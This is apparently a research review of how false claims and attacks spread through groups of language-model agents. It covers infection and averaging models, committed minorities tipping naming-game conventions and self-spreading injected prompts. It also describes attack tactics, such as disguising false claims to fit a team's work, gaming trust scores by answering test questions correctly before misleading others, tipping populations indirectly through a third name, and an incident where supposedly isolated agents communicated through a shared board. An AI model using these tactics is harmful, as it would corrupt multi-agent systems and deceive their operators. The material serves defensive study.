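A defender needs a model of how failures spread to search for the worst trigger set. Power engineers derive theirs from the physics of current. Researchers studying groups of language-model agents have borrowed models from the study of epidemics and human opinion, and checked how well they match recorded conversations. These models make conflicting predictions even on the basic question of whether adding honest agents makes a group safer.

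### Errors as infections

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, treated a false claim as an infection. An agent is infected once its output states the claim or relies on it. If s_i(t) is the probability that agent i is infected in round t, then

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) × s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − Π(1 − β × s_j(t))],

where the product covers every agent j whose messages agent i reads. β is the probability that an infected agent's message convinces a reader in one round, and δ is the rate at which infected agents drop the claim. The part in square brackets comes from the independent cascade model. Unlike in that model, an infected agent gets a new chance every round, and agents can recover.

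The researchers first tested the equation on groups of five agents with a meaningless codeword. An agent counted as infected only if it reproduced the codeword exactly. They ran each wiring 20 times for five rounds and looked for the values of β and δ that fitted best:

| Wiring | β | δ |
|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 |
| Chain with some links back | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| Star | 0.67 | 0 |
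| Every agent reads every other | 0.37 | 0.025 |

The fitted curves were typically within seven percentage points of the observed share of infected agents. But each curve had two adjustable parameters and only four points to match, so a close fit is weak evidence for the equation.

The variation in β is a bigger problem. β is meant to describe how readily an agent accepts a message, separately from the wiring, which is described by the list of who reads whom. Similar agents should then have a similar β in every group, but they don't. The equation predicts that one seed infects 94% of a fully connected group after one round if it uses the β fitted to the chain, but 50% if it uses the β fitted to that group. An engineer therefore can't measure β in one design and use it to predict how a rewired version would behave.

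Divided attention may explain part of the difference. In the fully connected group, each agent reads four messages instead of one, and most of them don't contain the codeword at first. The equation doesn't account for this, because messages from uninfected agents have no effect in it. The fitting method may also contribute. It starts every agent at the average infection level observed in the first round, although the real infection began with one agent. The first agent in a chain reads nobody, so its infection level in the fitted model can never rise above that starting value, and a higher β may compensate for this.

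Xie and colleagues then planted an outdated notice about a change of data source in teams of three or four agents, organised by six different software frameworks. Every agent ended up infected in five of the frameworks, and an average of 89% did in the sixth, LangChain. Several teams included a reviewer, but this didn't reliably stop the error.

When the researchers fitted the equation to logs of deliberate attacks on the same frameworks, β ranged from 0.22 to 0.985. It differed even between frameworks with the same basic wiring. The two chains had values of 0.985 and 0.59, and the two stars had values of 0.47 and 0.22. So β seems to summarise a whole workflow, including its roles and its rules for passing messages.

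Where an error started mattered greatly in the two star-shaped frameworks, LangGraph and CrewAI. An error planted in the coordinating agent infected 100% of agents in both, while one planted in a worker infected 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. One infected worker in a team of four would already be 25%, so in many runs no agent can have repeated the error, including the worker that received it.

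The equation doesn't predict such a large difference if β is the same in both directions. With LangGraph's fitted β of 0.47, a coordinator that reads an infected worker's output for five rounds has a 96% chance of accepting the claim, and would then infect the others. Either the coordinator accepts claims from workers much less readily than they accept its claims, or it rarely calls on the infected worker. Similarly, the coordinator in the ten-agent example needed to hear a claim from three workers before accepting it.

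### A warning sign that misses chains

Xie and colleagues also derived a condition for when a small error will grow. While few agents are infected, the number of infections is multiplied by about 1 − δ + βρ(A) each round, so the error grows if

βρ(A) > δ.

A is the matrix that records which agents read which others, and ρ(A) is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. This rule is the same as the epidemic threshold of 1/λ used to choose nodes for immunization.

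The condition can never hold for a one-way chain. A chain of five agents has no routes with five steps, so the fifth power of A, which counts those routes, is zero. All of A's eigenvalues are therefore zero, and the condition becomes 0 > δ, which is false however persuasive the agents are. LangChain and MetaGPT pass information only forwards, yet the planted error infected 89% of agents in one and 100% in the other.

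The condition describes whether an infection can persist. In a chain, no agent can reinfect the first one, so with any recovery the error eventually disappears. But a pipeline of agents usually runs once, and the error only has to reach the end. If each agent has one chance to pass the error on, with probability β = 0.92, the fifth agent receives it with probability 0.92⁴, or 72%.

The condition doesn't distinguish well between networks with loops either. They all have a ρ(A) of at least 1, and β was more than twice δ in every fit without a defence, so they all meet the condition. The condition can also hold when a defence works. With the researchers' strictest filter on AutoGen, a framework in which every agent reads the shared conversation, the fitted values were β = 0.05 and δ = 0. The condition still predicts growth, but only 8% of agents were infected by the end. Xie and colleagues call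 their indicator a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

### Opinions as averages

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* uses the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen proposed in 1990 to explain how people revise their opinions in groups. Each agent holds a belief, expressed as the probability it gives to each possible answer. In every round it mixes its original belief, its current belief and those of its neighbours:

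b_i(t+1) = γ × s_i + (1 − γ) × [α × b_i(t) + (1 − α) × Σ w_ij × b_j(t)].

Here s_i is the agent's original belief, and γ is its stubbornness, the weight it always gives to that belief. The agent gives weight α to its belief from the previous round and a share w_ij of its attention to agent j.

Suppose N agents all read one another. One is an attacker who always gives a false answer a probability of 1. The honest agents start at 0, pay equal attention to everyone else and have no memory of the previous round, so α = 0. Each reads the attacker and N − 2 honest agents. Once beliefs stop changing, every honest agent holds the same belief b, and

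b = (1 − γ) × [1 + (N − 2)b] / (N − 1).

Solving for b gives

b = (1 − γ) / (1 + γ(N − 2)).

If γ = 0, b is 1 for a group of any size, so one attacker who never gives way eventually convinces everyone, though this takes longer in a large group. After ten rounds, the honest agents' belief in the false answer is 0.89 in a group of six and 0.42 in a group of 20. Even a little stubbornness among the honest agents keeps the attacker from fully convincing them. With γ = 0.2, their belief settles at 0.44 in a group of six and 0.17 in a group of 20.

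In a star, the workers read only the hub. If the attacker is the hub, their belief settles at 1 − γ however many there are. An attacker who is a worker has to compete for the hub's attention before it can influence anyone else. The following table compares the average belief of honest agents in the model, for γ = 0.2, with the attack success that the researchers measured:

| Attacker's position | Predicted belief, 6 agents | Predicted belief, 20 agents | Measured success, 6 agents |
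|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 0.80 | 0.80 | 65% |
| Fully connected group | 0.44 | 0.17 | 33% |
| Worker in a star | 0.28 | 0.09 | 24% |

Attack success is the share of honest agents that began with the right answer and had a wrong one after ten rounds, counting only questions the group got right without an attacker. The value of 0.2 is an example, and a belief isn't the same as a changed answer, so the order of the rows matters more than how close the numbers are. The researchers found the same order across language models, although some models were far more vulnerable than others.

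The experiments tested six models on multiple-choice questions about common sense and about which software tool suits a request. When fitted to all ten rounds, the equation explained 85% to 98% of the variation in the agents' stated beliefs, depending on the model. When fitted only to the first seven rounds, it explained 77% to 97% of the variation in the last three.

Such groups usually settle in fewer than ten rounds, so predicting that beliefs would stay as they were in round seven might do nearly as well as these forecasts. Refitting the equation after each round improved the forecasts, which suggests that the agents' stubbornness or attention changes during a conversation.

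### Whether honest agents dilute an error

In the averaging model, honest agents pull one another back towards the right answer, so adding more of them weakens an attacker who isn't at the hub. In the infection model, the added agents can catch the infection and spread it. Suppose every agent reads every other and β is 0.37. Starting from a single seed, about three agents in a group of six are infected after one round, compared with about eight in a group of 20. An uninfected agent then has about a 27% chance of avoiding infection in the next round in the smaller group, but only 2% in the larger one. Without recovery, everyone in both groups is eventually infected.

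The size of the minimum trigger set therefore depends on the model. Suppose system-wide failure means that honest agents give the false answer a probability above 0.5. In the infection model without recovery, one seed is always enough if its messages can reach everyone. In the averaging model, k attackers in a fully connected group bring the honest agents to

b = (1 − γ)k / (k + γ(N − 1 − k)).

With 20 agents and γ = 0.2, four attackers bring the agents to 0.46 and five bring them to 0.51, so at least five are needed. In a star network of the same size, one attacker at the hub is enough.

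An experiment could distinguish between the two models by varying the size of a fully connected group from, say, five agents to 50 while keeping the language model, prompt and task the same. The infection model without recovery predicts that nearly everyone accepts the false claim at every size, while averaging with some stubbornness predicts that the final level of acceptance falls as the group grows. The runs would have to continue until beliefs stopped changing, because slow persuasion in a large group could look like dilution in a short run.

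A smaller test would use one agent at a time, giving it one false message together with zero, one, five or 20 correct ones. In the infection model, the correct messages make no difference. In the averaging model with γ = 0.2 and equal attention to each message, the agent's belief in the false answer after one round would be 0.8, 0.4, 0.13 and 0.04, respectively.

The available evidence supports the idea that extra honest agents dilute an attacker's influence on questions the agents can answer themselves. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* found that increasing the group from four agents to eight generally reduced attack success, though it helped less when the attacker was the hub. But those agents had all answered the question before they saw anyone else's answer, whereas the teams that received the notice about a data source had no obvious reason to doubt the notice. Agents may average other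 agents' views with their own if they already have an opinion, and otherwise copy what they receive. If so, adding honest agents would protect a group only against claims those agents can judge.

In both models, an attacker is most dangerous at the hub, so protecting the coordinator first makes sense whichever model is right.

### Herding on a shared total

In the song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues, agents influenced one another only through the running totals of recommendations. The experiment used 168,480 agents from 13 models and followed the design of Music Lab, which Salganik, Dodds and Watts ran with human participants and published in 2006. Each agent looked at 48 unfamiliar titles, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

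For each model, one population of 1,440 agents worked without seeing any totals, which showed how appealing each song was on its own. Another 16 populations of 720 agents saw the totals. In eight of these the titles were in random order, and in the other eight the most recommended songs came first. The researchers measured how far the totals shifted the recommendations with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

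D = Σ p_i × log(p_i / q_i),

where p_i is song i's share of all recommendations when agents see the totals and q_i is its share when they don't. D is zero if the totals make no difference.

On average, the divergence was about nine times as high as among the Music Lab participants when songs were in random order, and four times as high when popular songs came first. The comparison is rough because the Music Lab participants listened to the music, could try as many songs as they liked, and downloaded songs instead of recommending them.

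Early choices had a lasting effect. The following table covers the populations in which popular songs came first. It compares how closely later popularity followed the choices of the first 30 agents with how closely overall popularity followed the songs' own appeal, where 1 is a perfect correlation:

| Population | Correlation with the first 30 agents' choices | Correlation with the songs' own appeal |
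|---|---|---|
| People | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Reasoning models, average | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Other models, average | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.998 | 0.12 |

When the songs were not ordered by popularity, people followed the songs' appeal (0.74) much more closely than the early choices (0.32). Of the 13 language models, 12 still followed the early choices more closely than the songs' appeal.

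Whether such a cascade corrects itself depends on how strongly agents copy. Suppose each recommendation follows the current totals with probability h and the songs' own appeal otherwise. As the number of recommendations grows from m to n, the average gap between a song's share and the share its own appeal would give it is multiplied by (m/n)^(1−h). Between the 100th and the 2,500th recommendation, the gap shrinks to 20% of its size if agents copy half the time, but only to 72% if they copy 90% of the time. If agents favour the leading songs more than in proportion to their totals, the gap may never close.

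Hashemi and colleagues compared the first and second halves of each run. In 15 of the 16 human populations, popularity moved closer to the songs' own appeal. Among language models, it moved in either direction, and the average change was close to zero when popular songs came first. The runs can't show whether the errors would have corrected themselves later, since strong copying makes correction very slow.

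More capable models tended to copy less. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between divergence and a general index of capability was −0.85 when popular songs came first and −0.55 when they didn't, which was just short of statistical significance. In the first case, GPT-5 diverged about as much as people did, while Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as much. But 13 models is a small sample, and the higher-scoring ones also differed in size and training. Lower susceptibility also didn't guarantee self-correction.

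In this kind of cascade, an agent's influence depends on when it acts rather than on its position in the network. The first 30 agents are about 4% of a population of 720. If the same 30 acted last, they could hardly change the totals. A search that considers only which agents to compromise would miss this effect of timing.

### Independence between copies of one model

Many agent groups run several copies of one model, so a message that convinces one agent is likely to convince the others. The independent cascade model instead assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. Suppose ten agents read a message that convinces each of them with probability 0.5. If they react independently, at least eight accept it about 5% of the time. If they always react identically, all ten accept it 50% of the time. The expected number of agents convinced is five in both cases, so a search based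 on expected damage would rate the two groups the same.

Real copies probably fall somewhere between these extremes, because language models choose their words partly at random. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, attack success varied widely with the shared model. Averaged over the same three wirings and without a defence, attack success was 49% for groups of Ministral-3-14B and 9% for groups of GPT-OSS-120B. Mixing models might make failures less correlated, but Hashemi and colleagues used only one model per population and left mixed groups to future work.

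### Links, messages and memory that change

Classical searches start from a fixed map of links, but agents may choose whom to contact as they work. In AutoGen, the conversation so far determines who speaks next, and in LangGraph the coordinator decides which worker to call. An error can therefore change which agents it reaches. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described a July incident in which supposedly isolated agents communicated through a shared message board. A map of the intended links would have shown no path between them.

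Agents also rephrase what they read, whereas a power line carries the same kind of load wherever it goes. A small change in wording can make a claim far more convincing. In the attack tests by Xie and colleagues, a false claim inserted unaltered almost never reached the final output in most settings. When they disguised the same kind of claim to fit the team's work, it succeeded in 77% to 100% of runs on five of the six frameworks, and in 32% to 52% on CrewAI. β therefore depends on the wording as well as on the agents, and it may rise or fall each time an agent restates the claim. The codeword test excluded such changes by counting only exact copies.

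Averaging models also have difficulty with changing messages because they can't introduce new answers. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, the group's beliefs always stay within the range of its members' starting beliefs, so the group can never reach an answer that every agent ruled out at the start. Agents that reason together might find a correct answer, or invent a wrong one, that none of them held at first.

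The effect of memory is harder to assess. The infection equation depends only on who is infected now, whereas agents often reread a long conversation in which the error appears many times. Xie and colleagues argue that this repetition makes errors harder to correct later. They found that agents had produced contaminated output for an average of 1.0 round before a correction at step 2, and for 3.9 rounds before one at step 6. But this measure counts only rounds before the correction, so it would rise with time even if late corrections worked just as well. A better test would compare how many agents still held the false claim several rounds after an early correction with how many did after a late one.

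### Filtering claims and adjusting trust

Xie and colleagues built a filter that checks messages between agents without changing which agents communicate with each other. It splits each message into claims and compares them with a record of confirmed claims. Claims that follow from the record pass, and those that contradict it go back to the sender for rewriting. For the remaining claims, the fast mode attaches a warning, the strict mode checks each one against outside evidence, and the balanced mode checks only those from agents in influential positions.

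The researchers compared the filter with existing defences on three frameworks:

| Defence | Final output free of the error | Free of the error and usable | Tokens per usable, error-free result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents recheck their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Control of message routes | 76% | 16% | 13,323 |
| Safety check on whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| Claim filter, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
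| Claim filter, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Claim filter, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

Checking whole messages or controlling their routes often stopped the error by preventing the agents from doing their work. The claim filter avoided this because it could remove one claim and let the rest of the message through. Finding errors helped little unless the filter could also act on them. When the researchers switched off its ability to block or return claims, only 3% of final outputs were free of the error, compared with 2% without any defence.

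Some results fell below the averages. In LangGraph, the fast mode kept the error out of only 58% of final outputs against one kind of disguised claim. The filter also depends on the quality of its evidence, which in these tests included a knowledge base the researchers had built themselves. If a false claim entered the record as confirmed, the filter would send back messages correcting it.

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* instead reduces the attention that agents give to unreliable members. A system owner asks every agent ten questions with known answers and sets the agent's trust score to the square of its accuracy, so an agent that gets 80% right receives 0.64. The other agents see this score beside each of that agent's messages. For Qwen3-235B, this cut the attack success rate from 22% to 3%.

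Fixed trust scores made the group more vulnerable when the attacker answered the test questions correctly and began to mislead the others only afterwards. Because the agents were told to follow trusted members, attack success rose to 61% for Qwen3-235B, and from 9% without any defence to 95% for GPT-OSS-120B. Updating the scores on a random fifth of later questions reduced these figures to 8% and 15%, which left GPT-OSS-120B slightly more vulnerable than it was without trust scores. The method also needs questions whose answers the owner already knows, and these may be hard to find for the work that agents are meant to do.

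Making honest agents more stubborn also lowered attack success for most models, as the averaging model predicts. But stubborn agents are slower to accept a correct answer from another agent. Ministral-3-14B, the smallest model tested, remained highly vulnerable whatever its instructions, perhaps because it didn't follow them consistently.

Showing agents more of the alternatives may reduce herding, though every agent would have to read more. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents read the lyrics of 12 songs instead of four, both the divergence and the differences between populations shrank, although the main pattern remained. Making the models' choices less random had no such effect. These were checks on the results, and the study didn't test a defence against herding.

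## How few language-model agents can tip a population

The infection and averaging models give different limits on how many attackers a group can withstand. Experimenters can measure this limit directly by planting agents that never change their behaviour and counting how many are needed to win over the rest. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) reports such an experiment with groups of 24 and 48 language-model agents.

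### Committed minorities in the naming game

The experiments used the naming game, in which a population has to settle on a shared word without any central decision. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents pick a name at the same time. If the names match, both gain 100 points; otherwise both lose 50. Each agent's memory holds only its last few turns, and its prompt describes a game between two players without mentioning the population. Agents earn no points for agreement across the group, yet populations of all four models tested settled on a single name.

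To test how firmly a population held to its name, the researchers started every agent on the same name, either Q or M. They then introduced committed agents that always used the other name. They counted the population as tipped once it had adopted the new name and 95% of recent turns ended in a match.

| Model | Population | Committed agents needed to replace Q with M | Committed agents needed to replace M with Q |
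|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 1 (2%) | 6 (12.5%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 0 | 10 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |

These numbers come from ten runs of each test, or three for Llama 3. A similar experiment with people put the threshold at 25%.

For three of the four models, M was harder to overturn than Q, although single agents showed no clear preference on their first move. The difference came from how agents reacted to their memories. A Llama 3.1 agent that had played M and then Q, failing to match both times, chose M next in 85% of cases. After playing Q and then M, also without a match, it chose Q in only 45%. Testing only the first moves of single agents would therefore not show which name is easy to overturn.

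In this game, all the agents run the same model and any two can meet, so only the number of committed agents matters, not which agents they are. An experimenter can therefore find the minimum trigger set by testing one set of each size. For Llama 3.1 agents that start with Q, the minimum trigger set is empty because they switch to M by themselves.

Barrie and Törnberg objected that the models may recognise the game from their training data and reproduce its known result. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that such a model would keep an established name, because models asked for the best move in the game answer that it is to repeat a successful choice. Committed agents could then never overturn the name. That they do overturn it shows that the agents respond to what they have just seen,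 though their habit of copying a partner after a mismatch may still come from training. The habit might be weaker in tasks where agents have a reason to prefer one answer.

### Where the committed agents sit

In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed committed agents in networks of 10,000 agents. Asking a language model for every move would be impractical at that size. But with two names and a memory of five turns, an agent can have at most 1,365 different memories, so the researchers simulated the agents using tables of how likely a model is to choose each name after each memory.

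The tables came from *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), which found that group size affects the outcome differently in different models. A share measured among 24 agents may therefore not hold in a larger population, and real groups can be much larger. In the July 2026 incident with the shared message board, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

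Passaro and colleagues defined the critical share as the smallest share of committed agents that tips the population in at least half of 200 runs. In one of their networks, about half of the agents have four or five links and a few have up to 100. The first column of figures below gives the median critical share across four models and 11 pairs of names. The second gives the estimated share of places in all interactions that those agents fill, calculated from the network's distribution of links.

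| Position of committed agents | Critical share of agents | Their share of places in interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected agents | 2.6% | about 16% |
| Random agents | 16% | about 16% |
| Least-connected agents | 35% | about 17% |

Each interaction uses a randomly chosen link, so an agent with 50 links takes part about 12 times as often as one with four. Hubs therefore seem effective mainly because they interact more often. The same calculation gives about 13% for all three positions in a second network, where links are spread more evenly.

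Three positions are too few to establish that this rule holds for every set of agents. Committed agents with many neighbours in common might need a smaller share of the places, as they do in networks with fixed thresholds. If the rule did hold, finding a minimum trigger set would be easy. An attacker would take the best-connected agents in order until they filled 16% of the places, and a defender could remove the hubs' advantage by limiting how often any agent interacts.

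A threshold measured where every agent can meet every other may also be wrong for a sparser network. When committed agents were placed at random and promoted the less favoured name, the median share of them needed to tip a Phi-4 population was 29% if everyone could meet, but 13% if each agent had only four fixed partners. For Llama 3.1, the same change raised the share from 24% to 31%.

### What the committed agents promote

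The threshold also depends on which name the attackers promote. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) used equations for large populations to estimate the threshold for every pair among eight names. In one case with a DeepSeek model, 3% of agents were enough to replace one name with another, but the reverse change took more than 63%.

Attackers can sometimes use fewer agents by going through a third name. Suppose replacing A with B takes 50% of the agents, but replacing A with C takes 20% and C with B takes 25%. A committed group of 25% could then replace A with B in two steps, but not directly. Such shortcuts were uncommon. On fewer than 10% of the routes with one intermediate name, the shares needed for the two steps added up to less than the share needed for the direct change.

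The attackers may not need to establish the third name. In one Qwen population, changing the old name directly to the target took a committed group of 17% of the agents. A group of 14% succeeded by briefly promoting a third name before switching to the target. The old name survived if the group switched too early, and the third name took over if it switched too late. A search for the smallest set of agents would therefore also have to cover what they say and when. This is less of a problem in a power grid, where the usual search treats a line as either working or failed.

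A committed minority can also break a population's consensus without spreading its own opinion. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), when 10% of a population held stubbornly to one opinion, the rest did not adopt it but often stopped agreeing with one another. The consensus rate fell from 100% to 0% for a Llama model and from 100% to 83% for Gemma-4B. The same 10% is therefore a trigger set if failure means losing agreement, but not if it means adopting the minority's opinion. In the naming game, agents earn points for matching, which may explain why a minority can capture the whole population there.

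The title refers to the finding that the network's connectivity explained almost none of the variation in where opinions settled. Passaro and colleagues instead measured how many agents it takes to overturn an established name, so both results can be true.

### One faulty agent in a small team

Agents in a team have different jobs, so it matters which one fails. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested six systems of two to five agents, making one agent faulty at a time. The teams wrote code, solved mathematics problems, translated sentences and judged texts. Average performance fell by 23.7% in teams that passed work along a line, 10.5% in teams of equals and 5.5% in teams with a leader. The paper's conclusion instead gives drops of 12.1% and 9.2% for teams with a leader, depending on how the errors were introduced.

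The comparison may also favour teams with a leader because one of the two linear systems and one of the two systems of equals only wrote code, the task that errors damaged most.

Faults in agents that assign work did more harm than faults in agents that carry it out. In MetaGPT, a linear system modelled on a software company, the score for writing code was 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty engineer. In Camel, a pair of agents, the score was 25.3 when the agent giving instructions was faulty and 29.3 when its assistant was faulty.

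Damage in such teams does not always increase with the number of errors, because an added error sometimes improved the result. In one Camel run, the researchers inserted an obvious bug just below a mistake the assistant had already made. The other agent noticed the new bug and asked for a correction, and the assistant fixed both.

Huang and colleagues recovered most of the lost performance by telling agents to challenge one another's work and by adding an inspector that checked every message. In a three-agent coding team, a faulty agent lowered the score from 76.2 to 43.3, and the two measures together brought it back to 75.0.

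### When compromised agents recruit others

A committed agent only persuades other agents, whereas a self-spreading prompt turns them into attackers because it contains an instruction to pass it on. Researchers demonstrated such prompts before 2025, for example among email assistants. Newer models still have the underlying weakness. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, a survey of trading agents, cite tests in which instructions hidden in ordinary content worked against GPT-5-class, Claude 4.x and Gemini 3.x models.

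Whether one compromised agent can start a large outbreak depends on how many others it compromises on average. If it reaches c agents and each attempt succeeds with probability p, this average is

R = c × p.

An outbreak can keep growing only if R is above 1. With four contacts and a success probability of 0.2, R is 0.8, so each generation of compromised agents is smaller on average than the last. The outbreak ends after reaching about five agents, including the first. With a probability of 0.3, R is 1.2 and the outbreak can grow.

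Even then, it often dies out by chance. Let q be the probability that an outbreak started by one agent dies out. For this to happen, each of the four contacts must either resist, with probability 0.7, or become compromised and start an outbreak that itself dies out, with probability 0.3q. Therefore

q = (0.7 + 0.3q)⁴,

which gives q ≈ 0.60. One compromised agent starts a lasting outbreak about 40% of the time, and an attacker would need six separate starting points for a 95% chance.

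A channel with many readers makes outbreaks much easier. If ten agents read every message, R exceeds 1 once the success probability is above 10%. Wang and Saxena calculate from published success rates that one compromised agent could start an outbreak on such a channel, even if all the agents ran the model that resisted best in a recent test. They did not observe such an outbreak. The formula assumes that each compromised agent reaches new agents, so it overestimates the spread once many have been reached.

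*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) estimated a similar number for false claims in groups of six agents that answered questions over five rounds. It was 1.08 without a defence, and 0.81 when the system checked claims and isolated unreliable agents. In networks with hubs, the defence lowered it from 1.21 to 0.92. A value of 1.08 makes little difference over five rounds, multiplying the false claims by only about 1.5, but over fifty rounds in a large enough population it would multiply them by 47.

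Giving agents more contacts does not always make an attack spread further. In *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied a film recommender in which each user and each film has its own agent. In the main experiments they compromised 25% of each kind of agent and varied how many films a user agent considered per turn. A self-spreading message that blocks agents from working spread faster at first when user agents considered more films, but it ended at about the same level with two films as with three, and at a lower level with one. With planted misinformation, the share of affected user agents did not rise steadily with the number of films. Agents in this system keep rewriting their memories, which can erase part of what an attacker planted.

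Many agents can also fail at once without passing anything to one another. Wang and Saxena recorded how three recent models traded a stock, then simulated a market with hundreds of agents that made the same decisions. One fake headline crashed the market in every run with 400 agents, because the agents all sold their whole position at about the same time. The trigger was a shared source of news, so a search limited to sets of compromised agents would have missed it. Adding automatic trading halts and loss limits outside the model prevented the crash.

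### Whether anyone has searched for trigger sets

The experiments differ in what they varied and in what counted as failure:

| Study | Population | Models | Seeds | What counted as tipping | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flint Ashery and colleagues | 24 or 48 agents | Llama 2, 3 and 3.1; Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Varying number, all equivalent | Agreement on the new name | 0% to 67% needed |
| Passaro and colleagues | 10,000 simulated agents | Llama 3.1, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B, Phi-4 | Varying share, three positions | New name wins in half of runs | Medians of 2.6% to 35% in the network with hubs |
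| Flint and colleagues on indirect routes | Equations for large populations | Qwen2.5, Phi-4, Llama 3.2, a DeepSeek model | Varying share and names | New name takes over | From no agents needed to impossible |
| *Network Topology Does Not Matter* | Groups running one of six small models | Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral | 10% | Loss of consensus | Consensus rate fell for every model |
| Huang and colleagues | 2 to 5 agents | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o | One, in different roles | No cut-off; fall in score | Average falls of 5.5% to 23.7% |
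| Hu and colleagues | 100 users, 50 to 200 films | Qwen3-235B | 25% of each kind | No cut-off; share of other agents affected | Varied with links and type of attack |
| Wang and Saxena | 400 simulated traders | GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash | One fake headline | Market crash | Every run |

None of these studies searches combinations of agents. Some vary the number of seeds and others compare a few hand-picked positions, as in the attacker–worker comparisons in star-shaped groups, so they can't identify two agents that are harmless alone but dangerous together. In a software team, a reviewer may catch a faulty programmer's mistakes, and a faulty reviewer does no harm if the code is good. If both are faulty, the mistakes get through. Huang and colleagues made only one agent faulty at a time, so they could not have found such a pair.

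Testing every pair is feasible for a group of moderate size. Fifty agents form 1,225 pairs, so running each pair 100 times takes 122,500 simulations. A hundred runs per pair can identify a pair that usually causes failure, though telling small risks apart takes several times as many. Many pairs may also be equivalent. If one coordinator directs 49 identical workers, there are only two kinds of pair: the coordinator and a worker, or two workers.

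The amount of computation depends mostly on whether the simulation has to call a language model. If each run of the naming game lasts 30 rounds of 50 turns, with two calls per turn, testing all the pairs takes about 370 million calls. A table of choices like the one Passaro and colleagues used takes at most 1,365 prompts to build, and the simulation needs no calls after that. Nobody can build such a table for agents that exchange free text, because they could receive an almost unlimited number of different messages.

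Even with a table, testing every combination soon becomes impractical. If tipping a population of 50 agents takes 16% of them, each trigger set has eight members, and there are about 537 million sets of that size. A researcher could instead start with a larger set that tips the population and shrink it, as in delta debugging. Starting from 20 committed agents and trying to remove each one once would take 20 tests, or 2,000 simulations at 100 runs per test. If the cascade is monotone and every test gives the right answer, the remaining set is minimal, meaning that removing any agent would stop it from tipping the population, but a different trigger set could still be smaller.
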